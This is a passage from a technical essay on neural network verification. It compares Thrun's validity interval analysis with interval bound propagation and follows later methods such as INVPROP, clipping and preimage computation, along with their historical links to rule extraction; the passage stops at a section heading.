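The newer method helps considerably with the smaller changes to photographs but hardly at all with the larger ones. Gowal and colleagues had already certified 32.04% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 2018, so ReLU networks have gained less than four percentage points in eight years. The best result Melis and colleagues list for this setting, 40.39%, comes from a network with a special architecture.

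The teachers show how much difference the IBP term makes. The teacher for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 classified 88.67% of unaltered images correctly and withstood a strong attack on 72.41%. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images it tried, even with 1,000 seconds for each, though many of the underlying rules may well be true. The network that learned from this teacher withstood the attack on slightly fewer images, 68.39%, but the verifier certified 65.08%.

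Melis and colleagues report that tighter bounds consistently make training worse, and cite the explanation that they give a less continuous objective that is harder to optimise. Singh and colleagues describe a trade-off, since imprecise bounds can also restrict a network so much that it loses accuracy, as the table shows. The tighter intervals of validity interval analysis would therefore not necessarily help training, even if they took no extra computation.

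Simplicity has also helped IBP spread to other kinds of network. *Position* (2025) describes it as more general than methods based on linear relaxations, although those usually give tighter bounds. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applies it to networks that read sequences, including the LSTM and Mamba architectures. One set of tests allowed certain words to be replaced by synonyms, and no sampled input violated a certified bound.

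### What training cannot fix

Some of IBP's looseness remains however one trains the network. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove this with just three points on a line. The network should give a negative output at −2, a positive one at 0 and a negative one at 2. The points are two apart, so ideally the answer at each point would hold for every distance ε below 1 around it. A simple ReLU network achieves this:

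f(x) = 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = 1 − |x|

On the box [−ε, ε], each hidden unit has the interval [0, ε], so IBP gives the output the interval [1 − 2ε, 1]. This proves a positive output only if ε is below 1/2, although the output is positive for every ε below 1.

Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network, whatever its shape, allows IBP to confirm all three answers for every ε below 1. A network that gives the right answers must output 0 at both −1 and 1, because its sign changes there. They show that if a network has the same output at two points, IBP's output interval for some box strictly between them contains that value. IBP's interval for some box strictly between −1 and 1 therefore contains 0, so IBP cannot confirm that the output is positive there, even though the network never outputs 0 inside the box.

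This limit does not apply to validity interval analysis, as the same small network shows. Suppose the output is at most 0 for some x in [−ε, ε], with ε below 1. Then the two hidden activations must add up to at least 1. Neither can exceed ε, so each must be at least 1 − ε, which is above 0. But the first hidden unit is positive only if x is positive, and the second only if x is negative. The linear program for the input weights therefore has no solution, which proves the rule for every ε below 1. The forward pass alone is enough for the boxes around −2 and 2. Validity interval analysis can thus confirm all three answers for this network, and IBP cannot do this for any ReLU network.

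A second theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer and points that are spaced two apart and alternate between the classes. For any distance 0 < α ≤ 1, IBP cannot confirm the answers within α of every point if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points. For α = 0.1, 25 points are enough for IBP to fail, even though the boxes around them leave 90% of the line between neighbouring points free.

Mirman and colleagues seem to claim too much when they argue that these results explain why certified accuracy lags so far behind ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem concerns distances arbitrarily close to the halfway mark, while practical tests fix one distance in advance. Mirman and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate continuous functions, and that two hidden layers are enough. Suitable networks can therefore exist for a fixed distance,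 although training may not find them.

### The two methods side by side

| | Validity interval analysis | Interval bound propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prove rules that describe a trained network | Verify properties, and train networks that are easier to verify |
| Direction | Forward and backward, repeated | Forward, once |
| Constraints used | Input box, negated conclusion and any other linear constraints | Input box only; the conclusion serves as a final check |
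| Size of input region | From a single point to a large share of the input space | Any box, but usually a tiny one around a single input |
| Cost | Two linear programs per unit in each phase of every round | Two matrix products per layer |
| Use in training | Thrun applied it only to networks that were already trained | Supplies the worst-case error in certified training |

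## Where do modern verifiers use the backward half?

Most verifiers propagate bounds from the input region towards the output and use the rule's conclusion only at the end. Some now also assume, as Thrun did, that the output breaks the rule, and use this assumption to tighten the bounds of earlier layers. Unlike validity interval analysis, these verifiers also track how units in different layers depend on each other, which is enough to prove the rule for network B.

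### Contraction and bound tightening

Constraint solvers use the same forward and backward steps on ordinary equations. In *forward-backward contraction*, a program narrows the intervals of all variables in an equation by solving it for each variable in turn. Suppose z = x + y, where x and y lie in [0, 1] and z lies in [1.5, 3]. Going forward, z can be at most 2. Going backward, x = z − y is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and so is y. With many equations, the program repeats these steps until the intervals stop shrinking. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) describes Thrun's method as an application of this idea to neural networks.

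Thrun's linear programs can tighten bounds that plain contraction cannot, because they combine all the inequalities of a layer. Take x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂, with both variables in [0, 1]. Either inequality alone allows x₁ to reach 1, so contraction changes nothing. A linear program with both inequalities limits x₁ to at most 0.5. Contraction alone would still prove the rule for network A, because each step of that proof needs only one inequality.

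*Optimisation-based bound tightening* goes further than either by minimising and maximising each variable under all the constraints of the problem, or under a linear relaxation of them. Validity interval analysis is the special case in which each linear program contains only one layer of weights. A program containing both layers of network B implies that the four hidden activations add up to 2, so adding the negated conclusion leaves no solution.

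For ReLU units, the relaxation replaces a bent line with a triangle. If a unit's net input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its activation h satisfies

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z  and  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The triangle has an area of −l·u/2, so halving both bounds on z reduces the area to a quarter. Tighter bounds make the relaxation more accurate, which can tighten other bounds. If the bounds show that z cannot change sign, the triangle shrinks to a straight line and the relaxation of that unit is exact. However, every bound on every unit needs its own linear program, and each program now covers the whole network.

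### Sending polyhedra backward

Another remedy is to replace the boxes with polyhedra, which are regions bounded by flat faces. These faces can be slanted, so polyhedra preserve the relations that a box discards. Maire's *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra* (1999) uses them to work back from a region of outputs to the inputs that lead there. According to Forets and Schilling, the algorithm works with any transfer function but generally gives an approximate answer, because it replaces curves such as the logistic function with straight pieces. In 2003, Breutel, Maire and Hayward added a further approximation, based on nonlinear optimisation, to handle larger networks. These methods relied on assumptions about the range of inputs or activations that ruled out ReLU units.

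Forets and Schilling filled this gap with an algorithm that computes the exact *preimage*, the set of all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs, for networks whose transfer functions consist of straight pieces. It starts at the last layer and alternates between two steps. The step for the weights is simple: if the net inputs y = Wx + b have to satisfy Cy ≤ d, then x has to satisfy

CWx ≤ d − Cb

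This works even if W has no inverse. The step for the transfer function considers each combination of pieces separately. In one of their examples, two ReLU activations h₁ and h₂ must satisfy 0 ≤ −0.46h₁ + 0.32h₂ ≤ 1, and the algorithm looks for the net inputs z₁ and z₂ that make this true:

| Signs of the net inputs | Activations | Part of the preimage |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | z₁ and z₂ | The band 0 ≤ −0.46z₁ + 0.32z₂ ≤ 1 |
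| Only z₂ positive | 0 and z₂ | z₂ up to 3.125, with any z₁ ≤ 0 |
| Only z₁ positive | z₁ and 0 | Nothing, because −0.46z₁ is negative |
| Neither positive | 0 and 0 | The whole quadrant |

One band has become three pieces, each of which is passed back to the previous layer. With k layers of n units and b straight pieces per transfer function, the number of polyhedra can grow as bᵏⁿ. For three layers of ten ReLU units, that is 2³⁰, about a billion. Forets and Schilling found that most of the pieces are empty in practice, but listing them all was still infeasible for wide layers. On a small network, enclosing the result of each inverse transfer function in a box made the calculation about 100 times faster but the answer coarser.

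An exact preimage can prove a property without limits on the input. Forets and Schilling trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to approximate x²/20. The preimage of y ≤ 0 was empty, so the network's output is positive for every real x.

They also repeated an XOR experiment from a 1994 technical report by Thrun, passing intervals forward and backward through a network with two logistic hidden units. In one run, they restricted x₁ and assumed an output of at least 0.5. The intervals settled with x₂ at most 0.41 and the output at most 0.86, whereas a forward pass alone would have allowed outputs up to 0.94. In another run, they restricted both inputs to low values and again assumed an output of at least 0.5. The intervals became empty after one round, which proves that no inputs in that range produce an output of at least 0.5.

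The paper prints the restriction on x₁ as [0, 2] throughout, which cannot be right because the inputs range from 0 to 1. The printed weights reproduce the first result if x₁ lies in [0.8, 1], and the second if both inputs lie in [0, 0.2]. Judging by the figures, the rerun seems to have used plain intervals. Thrun's linear programs, which combine the inequalities of both hidden units, would lower the limit on x₂ to about 0.38.

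### Carrying formulas instead of numbers

Going backward is not the only way to preserve relations between units. Wang, Pei and colleagues introduced the verifier ReluVal in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018). A *symbolic interval* describes a unit's possible values with formulas in the network's inputs, and the verifier turns them into numbers as late as possible. For network B, the formulas for the hidden activations are x, 1 − x, x and 1 − x. Their sum is

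x + (1 − x) + x + (1 − x) = 2

so the output's net input is exactly 0.5, and a single forward pass proves the rule.

The formulas stay exact only while the network behaves linearly. When a ReLU unit's net input could be positive or negative, ReluVal switches to constant bounds for that unit. *Linear bound propagation*, the approach behind the CROWN family of verifiers, instead keeps linear lower and upper bounds on the unit's value. The upper bound comes from the slanted top of the triangle. The lower bound can be h ≥ αz for any α between 0 and 1, and newer versions adjust α by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

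The network f(x) = 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) shows the benefit. On the box [−ε, ε], interval bound propagation gives a lower bound of 1 − 2ε. The linear formulas are

max(0, x) ≤ (x + ε)/2  and  max(0, −x) ≤ (−x + ε)/2

When we add them, x cancels and leaves ε, so the lower bound on f is 1 − ε, which is the true minimum.

Many of these verifiers build their formulas by starting at the output and substituting one layer at a time until only inputs remain. This calculation runs backward, but unlike Thrun's backward pass, it assumes nothing about the output. Kotha, Brix and colleagues point out in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) that before 2023, the fast methods of this kind could use constraints only on the input.

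If the bounds are still too loose, verifiers use *branch and bound*. They split the problem into subproblems, compute bounds for each and split again wherever the proof fails. They can split the input box, as in the earlier examples, or split on a ReLU unit, so that its net input is at least 0 in one subproblem and at most 0 in the other. Once the sign of every ReLU unit's net input is fixed, the network is linear and a linear program can settle the subproblem. The number of subproblems can double with every unit, so settling them early saves a lot of computation.

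### Adding the output constraint to linear bounds

Kotha and colleagues added the missing constraint with an algorithm called INVPROP. It looks for

min cᵀx  subject to  x in the input region and f(x) in the assumed output set

The vector c determines what to bound. If it selects a single input, the result is a lower bound on that input that holds for any counterexample. The algorithm can also replace cᵀx with the net input of any hidden unit, which makes it a form of optimisation-based bound tightening.

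The exact problem needs a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit and is NP-complete. Replacing each unit with its triangle gives a linear program, but solving one for every bound would take too long. INVPROP therefore works with the program's *dual*, which removes the output constraint and adds a penalty for violating it. A one-unit network with net input 4x − 2 is enough to show how this works. Suppose x lies in [0, 1], and we want the largest x for which the net input is at most 0. For any penalty γ ≥ 0, this x cannot exceed

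the maximum of x − γ(4x − 2) over 0 ≤ x ≤ 1

With γ = 0, the constraint has no effect and the bound is 1. The bound is 0.6 with γ = 0.2 and reaches the true answer, 0.5, with γ = 0.25. Every penalty gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve γ by gradient ascent on a graphics processor and stop at any time without losing soundness. Thrun's method is also sound if it stops between rounds, but each of its linear programs has to run to completion.

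INVPROP also has to repeat its passes, because a hidden unit's bounds depend on later layers as well as earlier ones, so tightening one bound can tighten others. In one test, repetition reduced the total width of a hidden layer's intervals by about two orders of magnitude and the volume of the final region by about four.

Kotha and colleagues first tested INVPROP on preimages. In two tasks, a network controlled a system, and the aim was to enclose all the states from which the system would hit an obstacle. One system was a "double integrator", which has a position and a velocity, and the other was a quadrotor drone. A third task was to enclose the inputs that a classifier treats as similar to its training data.

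| Task | Measure (lower is better) | Comparison method | INVPROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, ten steps before the collision | Enclosed volume divided by true volume | 4,021 in 43 seconds | 1.46 in 18 seconds |
| Quadrotor, one step before the collision | Enclosed volume | 0.064 in 662 seconds | 0.0000249 in 214 seconds |
| Classifier | Enclosed volume divided by true volume | 1.47 in 1,562 seconds | 4.39 in 4 seconds, or 1.14 in 12 seconds with the input region split in four |

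The comparison method for the first two tasks, ReBreach-LP, uses linear programs. For the classifier, the comparison method solved the exact problem with binary variables. Its ratio still exceeds 1 because it describes the preimage with a single convex region, and the true preimage is not convex. Four looser regions fit better than one region computed exactly, and they take far less time to compute. For the quadrotor, the paper reports a 257-fold improvement, but the volumes it lists give a factor of about 2,570.

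The gains were much smaller when Kotha and colleagues checked whether small changes to an image could change how a network classified it. On four MNIST networks with 50 images each, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 149 of the 200 cases without INVPROP and 154 with it. DeepSRGR, an earlier method that used the output constraint in linear programs, proved 133. It averaged 781 to 8,960 seconds per case, depending on the network, while α,β-CROWN with INVPROP averaged 1 to 9 seconds. On an object-detection network with 167,000 units, INVPROP raised the number of proofs from 48 to 54 out of 116 difficult cases.

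The size of the input region probably explains much of this difference. In an image test, the tiny input box already gives fairly tight bounds, so the output constraint adds little. When the inputs can lie almost anywhere, bounds from the input alone are, as Kotha and colleagues put it, "almost vacuous", and most of the useful information comes from the output constraint. Thrun's rules often covered large regions, where a backward phase helps most.

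Using the output constraint throughout a network also makes INVPROP's computation grow with the square of the number of layers, whereas computation for ordinary verification grows linearly. In the image tests on the object-detection network, Kotha and colleagues applied INVPROP only to the last two hidden layers.

### Approximating a preimage from inside and outside

INVPROP computes an outer approximation of the preimage, which contains every input that leads to the assumed outputs but may also contain others. Validity interval analysis does the same with its shrinking boxes. Finding inputs that certainly belong to a class requires an inner approximation, which contains only inputs in the preimage.

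*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) presents an algorithm that builds an under-approximation of the preimage from separate polytopes, which are bounded polyhedra. It splits the input region or the ReLU units and uses linear bounds on each piece. For example, if 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 is a lower bound on the output, then the output is positive for every input that satisfies the single inequality 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0. The algorithm can stop at any time and return the polytopes found so far. A single polytope can follow a slanted boundary exactly, whereas Thrun's general-to-specific search needs more and more axis-aligned boxes to approximate it closely.

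*PREMAP* (2024) combines inside and outside approximations. In one example, a network with two hidden layers of ten units classifies each point in a square by which of four parking lots contains it. The preimage of "parking lot 1" is the part of the square where the first output is at least as large as each of the other three. Ordinary verification would only check whether a chosen box lies entirely within this preimage.

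Computing a preimage exactly is harder than answering one such question. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes the task as #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Some recent methods therefore provide guarantees that hold only with high probability. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), for example, builds regions from samples with a method inspired by random forests, which combine many decision trees. These regions may contain some inputs of the wrong class. As with Trepan, allowing such exceptions makes the method faster and the descriptions shorter.

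### Clipping subproblems

In branch and bound, verifiers use the backward half to shrink subproblems that they cannot settle as a whole. Often a large part of such a subproblem is already safe, and removing that part leaves less to split.

*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) does this with *zonotopes*, symmetrical shapes made up of points c + Gβ, where c is the centre, G is a matrix and every entry of β lies between −1 and 1. As a zonotope passes through the network, c and G change, but the original entries of β still describe the input. Each ReLU unit that needs an approximation adds an entry to β for the error. The same β therefore describes both an input and its output, so a condition on the output becomes a condition on the input.

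In one example from Koller and colleagues, the inputs are β₁/√2 and β₂/√2, and the first output is 1 + β₁/2 − β₂/2. Outputs of at least 1.5 are unsafe, so an unsafe input must satisfy β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1. This leaves only one corner of the input square, an eighth of its area. The verifier discards the rest, computes tighter bounds for what remains and repeats the process. In another example, no inputs remained after four rounds, which proved the property. The procedure uses only matrix operations, so a graphics processor can handle many subproblems at once. Koller and colleagues built it into the verifier CORA.

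*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) obtains its conditions from linear bound propagation. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1] and the verifier has found the lower bound 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 for an output that should be positive. Every counterexample must then satisfy 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the box to fit this condition, which lowers the upper limit on x₁ from 1 to 0.5. Like Thrun's backward phase, it minimises and maximises each input under linear constraints, but each constraint summarises the whole network instead of one layer of weights. A short formula gives the exact bounds for a single constraint. When there are several, relaxed clipping applies them separately and may miss tighter bounds that they imply together.

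*Complete clipping* uses the condition directly to bound hidden units. If a hidden unit's net input is x₁ + x₂, its maximum over the original box is 2, and over the clipped box it is 1.5. Under the condition itself, the maximum is only 1. To find it, complete clipping uses the same kind of dual as INVPROP, with a single penalty β:

β + max(0, 1 − 2β) + max(0, 1 − β)

The slope of this function changes only at β = 0.5 and β = 1, so the program sorts these points and finds the lowest value, which is 1. With several constraints, it adjusts one penalty at a time. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear programming solver that they stopped after ten steps. The two methods' bounds were about equally accurate.

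Clipping was added to α,β-CROWN and tested on three benchmarks for which the verifier splits the input region. LSNC concerns the stability of systems controlled by neural networks, ACAS Xu concerns aircraft collision avoidance, and NN4Sys covers networks that perform tasks inside computer systems, such as database indexing.

| Benchmark | Subproblems: no clipping / complete clipping | Time: no clipping | Time: relaxed clipping | Time: complete clipping |
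|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | 142.3 million / 5.3 million | 115 s | 99 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million / 1.5 million | 281 s | 151 s | 169 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million / 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

The 96% reduction for LSNC saved only about a quarter of the time, and on NN4Sys complete clipping took longer than no clipping. The times without clipping come from the 2024 competition, so differences in hardware may affect the comparison. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce a more favourable estimate from α,β-CROWN's developers, who put the savings in both problem size and time at over 50% for stability problems of this type.

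The strongest evidence for complete clipping comes from problems that verifiers could not solve before. On one large drone-control problem, α,β-CROWN found a proof in 29 hours with complete clipping, but found none within three days with relaxed clipping or no clipping. On image networks, where the verifier splits ReLU units, the gains were again modest, with the number of proofs rising from 119 to 126 on CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet.

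Clipping still bounds each hidden unit separately. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) also derives bounds on several units together, but only for selected units, to limit the computation. In Network B, for example, h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1 and h₃ + h₄ ≥ 1 would be enough to prove the rule, but no bound on a single unit is. The paper calls a constraint a "lemma" if it holds in every run whose input lies in the given region and whose output lies in the assumed set. Thrun's shrunken intervals fit this definition.

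### What verifiers can settle in 2026

α,β-CROWN, which won the July 2026 verification competition, includes INVPROP and clipping. According to Ladner and colleagues, it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It gave one incorrect result. Vibecheck came second with 3,108.

Two simpler entries give a rough idea of what the additional techniques contribute. Agate, an unfinished tool that combines interval bound propagation with input splitting, produced 254 proofs. SuperSimple, which uses linear bound propagation without splitting, produced 544. Both are far below the winner's 1,982, although the comparison is not entirely fair because Agate did not enter every benchmark. The results do not show how many of the winner's proofs depended on the output constraint.

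The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier, appeared in only 18 problems, while almost a third of all problems involved sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. Before the competition, one of the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 image problems for six networks that certified training had made easier to verify. It failed to settle 5% of the problems within 1,000 seconds each, and 14% for the worst network.

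Most of the image problems concern small boxes around individual inputs. The cersyve benchmark is closer to Thrun's rules, because its safety properties must hold for every state that a controlled system can occupy within given limits. Its networks have two to six inputs, about as many as Thrun's robot arm. The benchmark supplied 12 of the 3,373 problems.

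## Did modern verification descend from it?

Validity interval analysis is a precursor to neural network verification in that it came well before verification became a field and contains an important part of what verifiers now do. But its documented influence is almost entirely within rule extraction. The researchers who founded verification started from program analysis and logic solvers.

### Earlier, with part of the same idea

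*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) traces the field to a "seminal contribution" that Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published in 2010, and says verification has since been more than "a theoretical possibility". But Thrun had already gone beyond theory by 1995, proving rules about a trained network that predicted the position of a robot arm.

Pulina and Tacchella happened to choose nearly the same test as Thrun. According to *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), a blog post about their paper, they trained a network to predict the position of an arm's tip from its joint angles, then proved that the prediction always stays within a safe region. They used three hidden units and 141 training examples, compared with five and 8,192 in Thrun's experiment.

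Gallant's 1993 test was as early as Thrun's validity interval analysis and already used the same forward pass as interval bound propagation. Thrun's contribution was to narrow the intervals using the negated conclusion. Output-constrained bound tightening depends on the same step, so it is the modern method that most closely resembles validity interval analysis.

### Followers in rule extraction

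Thrun's test soon became an optional part of another method. In 1994, Craven and Shavlik treated rule extraction as a learning problem. *Explanation from Neural Networks* (Corbett-Clark, 1998) describes their algorithm as using one procedure to generate examples and another, called SUBSET, to check whether a proposed rule is valid. Either validity interval analysis or a more efficient version of Towell and Shavlik's algorithm can serve as SUBSET. The experiments used only networks without a hidden layer, where simple worst-case sums are enough to prove a rule.

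The closest follower is probably an interval-based method by Palade, Neagu and Patton from about 2001. They say it works much like Thrun's, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues list it with Thrun's papers under the name "VIA".

Filer and Austin developed a similar test in 1996, although Corbett-Clark's account does not show that they built on Thrun. They searched recursively for boxes in the input space and used interval arithmetic to verify that the network assigned all inputs in each box to the same class. Their method is essentially interval bound propagation with input splitting, the combination that the verifier Agate used in the 2026 competition.

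Filer and Austin also needed long lists of rules. On a dataset with only two inputs, 947 rules were 88% accurate, compared with 96% for the network. A proved rule cannot disagree with the network, so the difference presumably comes from inputs that no rule covered. On a dataset with four inputs, about 2,000 rules came close to the network's accuracy, but cutting the list to about 60 rules lowered their accuracy by roughly 20%.

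*A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic* (Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez, 2003) presented a faster way to grow boxes. Suppose the network's output for class C at some starting point is 0.9, or [0.9, 0.9] as an interval. The algorithm sets a target of [0.5, 1] for class C and [0, 0.5] for every other class. It then uses gradient descent to move both ends of each input interval to bring the output intervals closer to their targets. Because the target for C is wider than a single number, the starting point expands into a box.

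If the final output intervals lie within their targets, this forward pass proves the rule for the whole box. Thrun's method uses the assumed output to exclude inputs, whereas this method uses the target output to search for a larger rule.

The algorithm repeats this from a grid of starting points and skips any point that an existing rule covers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested it on ten networks for each of four datasets. In the table below, coverage is the share of random points to which at least one rule applies, counting only points where exactly one output unit is active.

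| Dataset | Grid spacing | Average number of rules | Average coverage | Fewest rules for one network | Coverage for that network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance scale | 0.2 | 331 | 74.2% | 323 | 75.0% |
| Balance scale | 0.13 | 746 | 83.1% | 671 | 82.0% |
| Liver disorders | 0.2 | 6,357 | 92.6% | 64 | 100% |
| Liver disorders | 0.13 | 19,290 | 85.1% | 1 | 89.3% |
| MONK's problem 1 | 0.2 | 8,900 | 81.1% | 5,036 | 82.4% |
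| MONK's problem 1 | 0.13 | 47,211 | 81.3% | 35,842 | 82.6% |
| MONK's problem 2 | 0.2 | 7,288 | 93.2% | 64 | 100% |
| MONK's problem 2 | 0.13 | 12,943 | 83.2% | 1 | 87.6% |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues emphasise that one rule can cover 86% of a network's input space and that 64 rules can cover all of it. These are the best cases among ten networks, and they probably come from networks that put almost every input in the same class. On average, the algorithm extracted thousands of rules for the same datasets. For MONK's problem 1, it extracted more than 47,000 on average with the finer grid, although four rules are enough to describe the target concept.

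The grid also makes the computation grow exponentially with the number of inputs. With a spacing of 0.2, each input has six grid values if both ends count, so six inputs have 46,656 possible starting points and ten have about 60 million.

Despite the resemblance, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues cite Thrun only in a list of existing extraction methods. They adapted a 1989 algorithm by Linden and Kindermann that uses gradient descent to adjust the inputs toward a desired output.

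### Certifying networks for aircraft

In the early 2000s, some researchers considered using rule extraction for safety certification. Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, found several experimental approaches to checking networks but no dominant one. Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004), in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, extracted rules from a network for adaptive flight control to see whether such rules, together with other techniques, could help verify a network in a safety-critical role. Their geometric method produced rules that agreed completely with one trained instance of the network.

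Thrun's validity interval analysis would not have worked on this network without changes, because it needs units that apply a monotone function to a weighted sum. The network is a dynamic cell structure, a kind of self-organising map in which each unit represents a reference point in the input space and responds to inputs near it.

Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, also wanted guarantees for aircraft, but they used networks built from polynomials and Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly a function can change, instead of rules. If a network's output changes by at most 2 per unit of input, the outputs at a test point and at another input 0.01 away differ by at most 0.02. A finite set of tests can therefore guarantee bounds for all the inputs in between. Their methods formed the basis of a software tool that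 was going through qualification with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

### A separate origin in program analysis

Pulina and Tacchella drew on *abstract interpretation*, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs. An analyser computes with sets that contain every value a variable could have, instead of running the program on one input after another. An interval is one of the simplest such sets.

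Their method replaces the network with an "abstract" version that allows every output the real network can produce, and possibly others. The solver HySAT then searches for an input that gives an unsafe output. If none exists, the real network is safe. If HySAT finds one, the program checks whether the real network also gives an unsafe output for that input. If not, the counterexample is "spurious", so the program makes the abstraction more precise and tries again.

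Thrun's proofs likewise rule out failures in a set that may be larger than necessary. But validity interval analysis leaves a rule undecided when it finds no contradiction, whereas Pulina and Tacchella's program can check whether each counterexample it finds is real. Pulina and Tacchella also added spurious counterexamples to the training data and found that the retrained network's outputs stayed closer to the safe range.

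Later researchers developed both parts of this approach. In 2017, Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, which extends the simplex algorithm to handle ReLU units and splits the problem into cases when necessary. AI², which Gehr and colleagues published in 2018, uses abstract interpretation to propagate boxes and more precise shapes through a network. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev then used the same theory to train networks, in a method called differentiable abstract interpretation.

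Surveys describe the field's background in similar terms. Singh and colleagues present neural network analysis as an extension of program analysis that had to solve substantially different problems. Liu and colleagues write that verification methods borrow from reachability analysis, optimisation and search. Validity interval analysis would fit under optimisation, but they do not list rule extraction as an influence.

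### What later researchers cited

Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 paper has 18 references, including the Cousots' 1977 paper, but none to Thrun or to work on rule extraction. It cites a 2007 paper on safety-critical networks by Kurd, Kelly and Austin. This is probably the same Austin who verified rules with Filer in 1996, which would give the two fields an author in common. The connection is weak because the cited paper is not his work with Filer.

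de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009), in *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, came even closer to Thrun's method without citing it. They wanted to find the inputs that give a trained network's highest output, a problem that arises in reinforcement learning when a program has to choose the best action. None of their 38 references is to Thrun or to work on rule extraction. They trace their approach to Ramon Moore's 1966 book on interval analysis.

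Their algorithm splits the input region into boxes and computes an output interval for each. It discards any box whose highest possible output is below the best output already found. It can also shrink boxes by bounding the network's derivatives. Suppose the best known output is 0.9, the output at x = 0 is 0.5, and the slope is never above 2. An input x > 0 can then reach 0.9 only if 0.5 + 2x ≥ 0.9, so the algorithm can remove every x below 0.2.

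Like Thrun's backward phase, this step uses a condition on the output to exclude inputs. De Weerdt and colleagues also encountered the loss of information that affects validity interval analysis on network B. They call it the "dependency effect". They addressed it by bounding the network's output with polynomials in the inputs, much as later verifiers use linear formulas.

In 2023, Forets and Schilling noted a similar gap in research on backward reachability, which computes the states from which a system controlled by a network could reach a given set. They wrote that recent researchers seemed unaware of earlier work by Thrun, Maire and others. They suggested that Maire's results may have remained obscure because networks of the time did not use piecewise linear transfer functions such as ReLU, for which the preimage calculation is exact.

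The work also remained easy for rule-extraction researchers to miss. Wurm believed in 2025 that nobody had yet tried to verify extracted rules, overlooking Filer and Austin as well as Thrun.

A researcher who did not cite Thrun may still have heard of him, but a claim that verification descends from validity interval analysis needs positive evidence. Similar methods are not enough, because interval arithmetic and the simplex algorithm are both decades older than Thrun's work, and different groups could easily have combined such tools independently.

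### Did the "black-box" label hide it?

The term "pedagogical" comes from an influential 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, which contrasted pedagogical methods with "decompositional" ones, those that extract rules from individual units. Before Zilke, Zhou (2004) followed this scheme in *Rule Extraction* and named validity interval analysis as a typical pedagogical method, alongside Trepan.

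The mistake is understandable because Zhou's description of pedagogical methods combines two properties. These methods treat the network as opaque, and they extract rules that map inputs directly to outputs. Trepan does both, but Thrun's method does only the second.

Corbett-Clark had already proposed a better category in 1998: "functional" methods, which send whole sets of values through a network instead of individual inputs. The category contains only Thrun's method and Filer and Austin's, but its description would also fit much of modern verification.

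The "pedagogical" label may have made Thrun's work harder to find, because someone looking for ways to compute guaranteed bounds from a network's weights would have little reason to read about black-box methods. This is an inference, and there are other plausible explanations. For example, El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that research on rule extraction declined after the 1990s, so fewer people were left to pass the idea on when verification began to grow.

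The two fields also published in different places and used different terms. The 2016 blog post describes a search for work on verifying neural networks, in which Pulina and Tacchella's paper was the first relevant result in the software verification literature. The post then raises the questions of what safety could mean for a network that classifies inputs and what a sound approximation of such a network would look like. Thrun had answered a version of both questions in 1995, but in a paper about rule extraction.

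The label probably mattered less than this separation. De Weerdt and colleagues explicitly used interval analysis on neural networks but cited no work on rule extraction, so a more accurate label within that field would probably not have helped them find Thrun's work.

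## What does it show about the link between rule extraction and verification?

Rule extraction and verification have separate histories, but both study statements that a condition on a network's input implies a condition on its output. A verifier is given such a statement and tries to prove or disprove it, while a rule extractor is given only the network and has to find statements worth checking.

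Extracting rules that are certain to be correct is a search that calls a verifier. Thrun's program already worked this way. The search generated a larger box, and validity interval analysis tested it. Any other sound test would work with the same search. A modern verifier would also give the search more information, because it often returns a counterexample when a candidate rule is false, and the search could then avoid every box that contains that point.

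### Rules from patterns of active units

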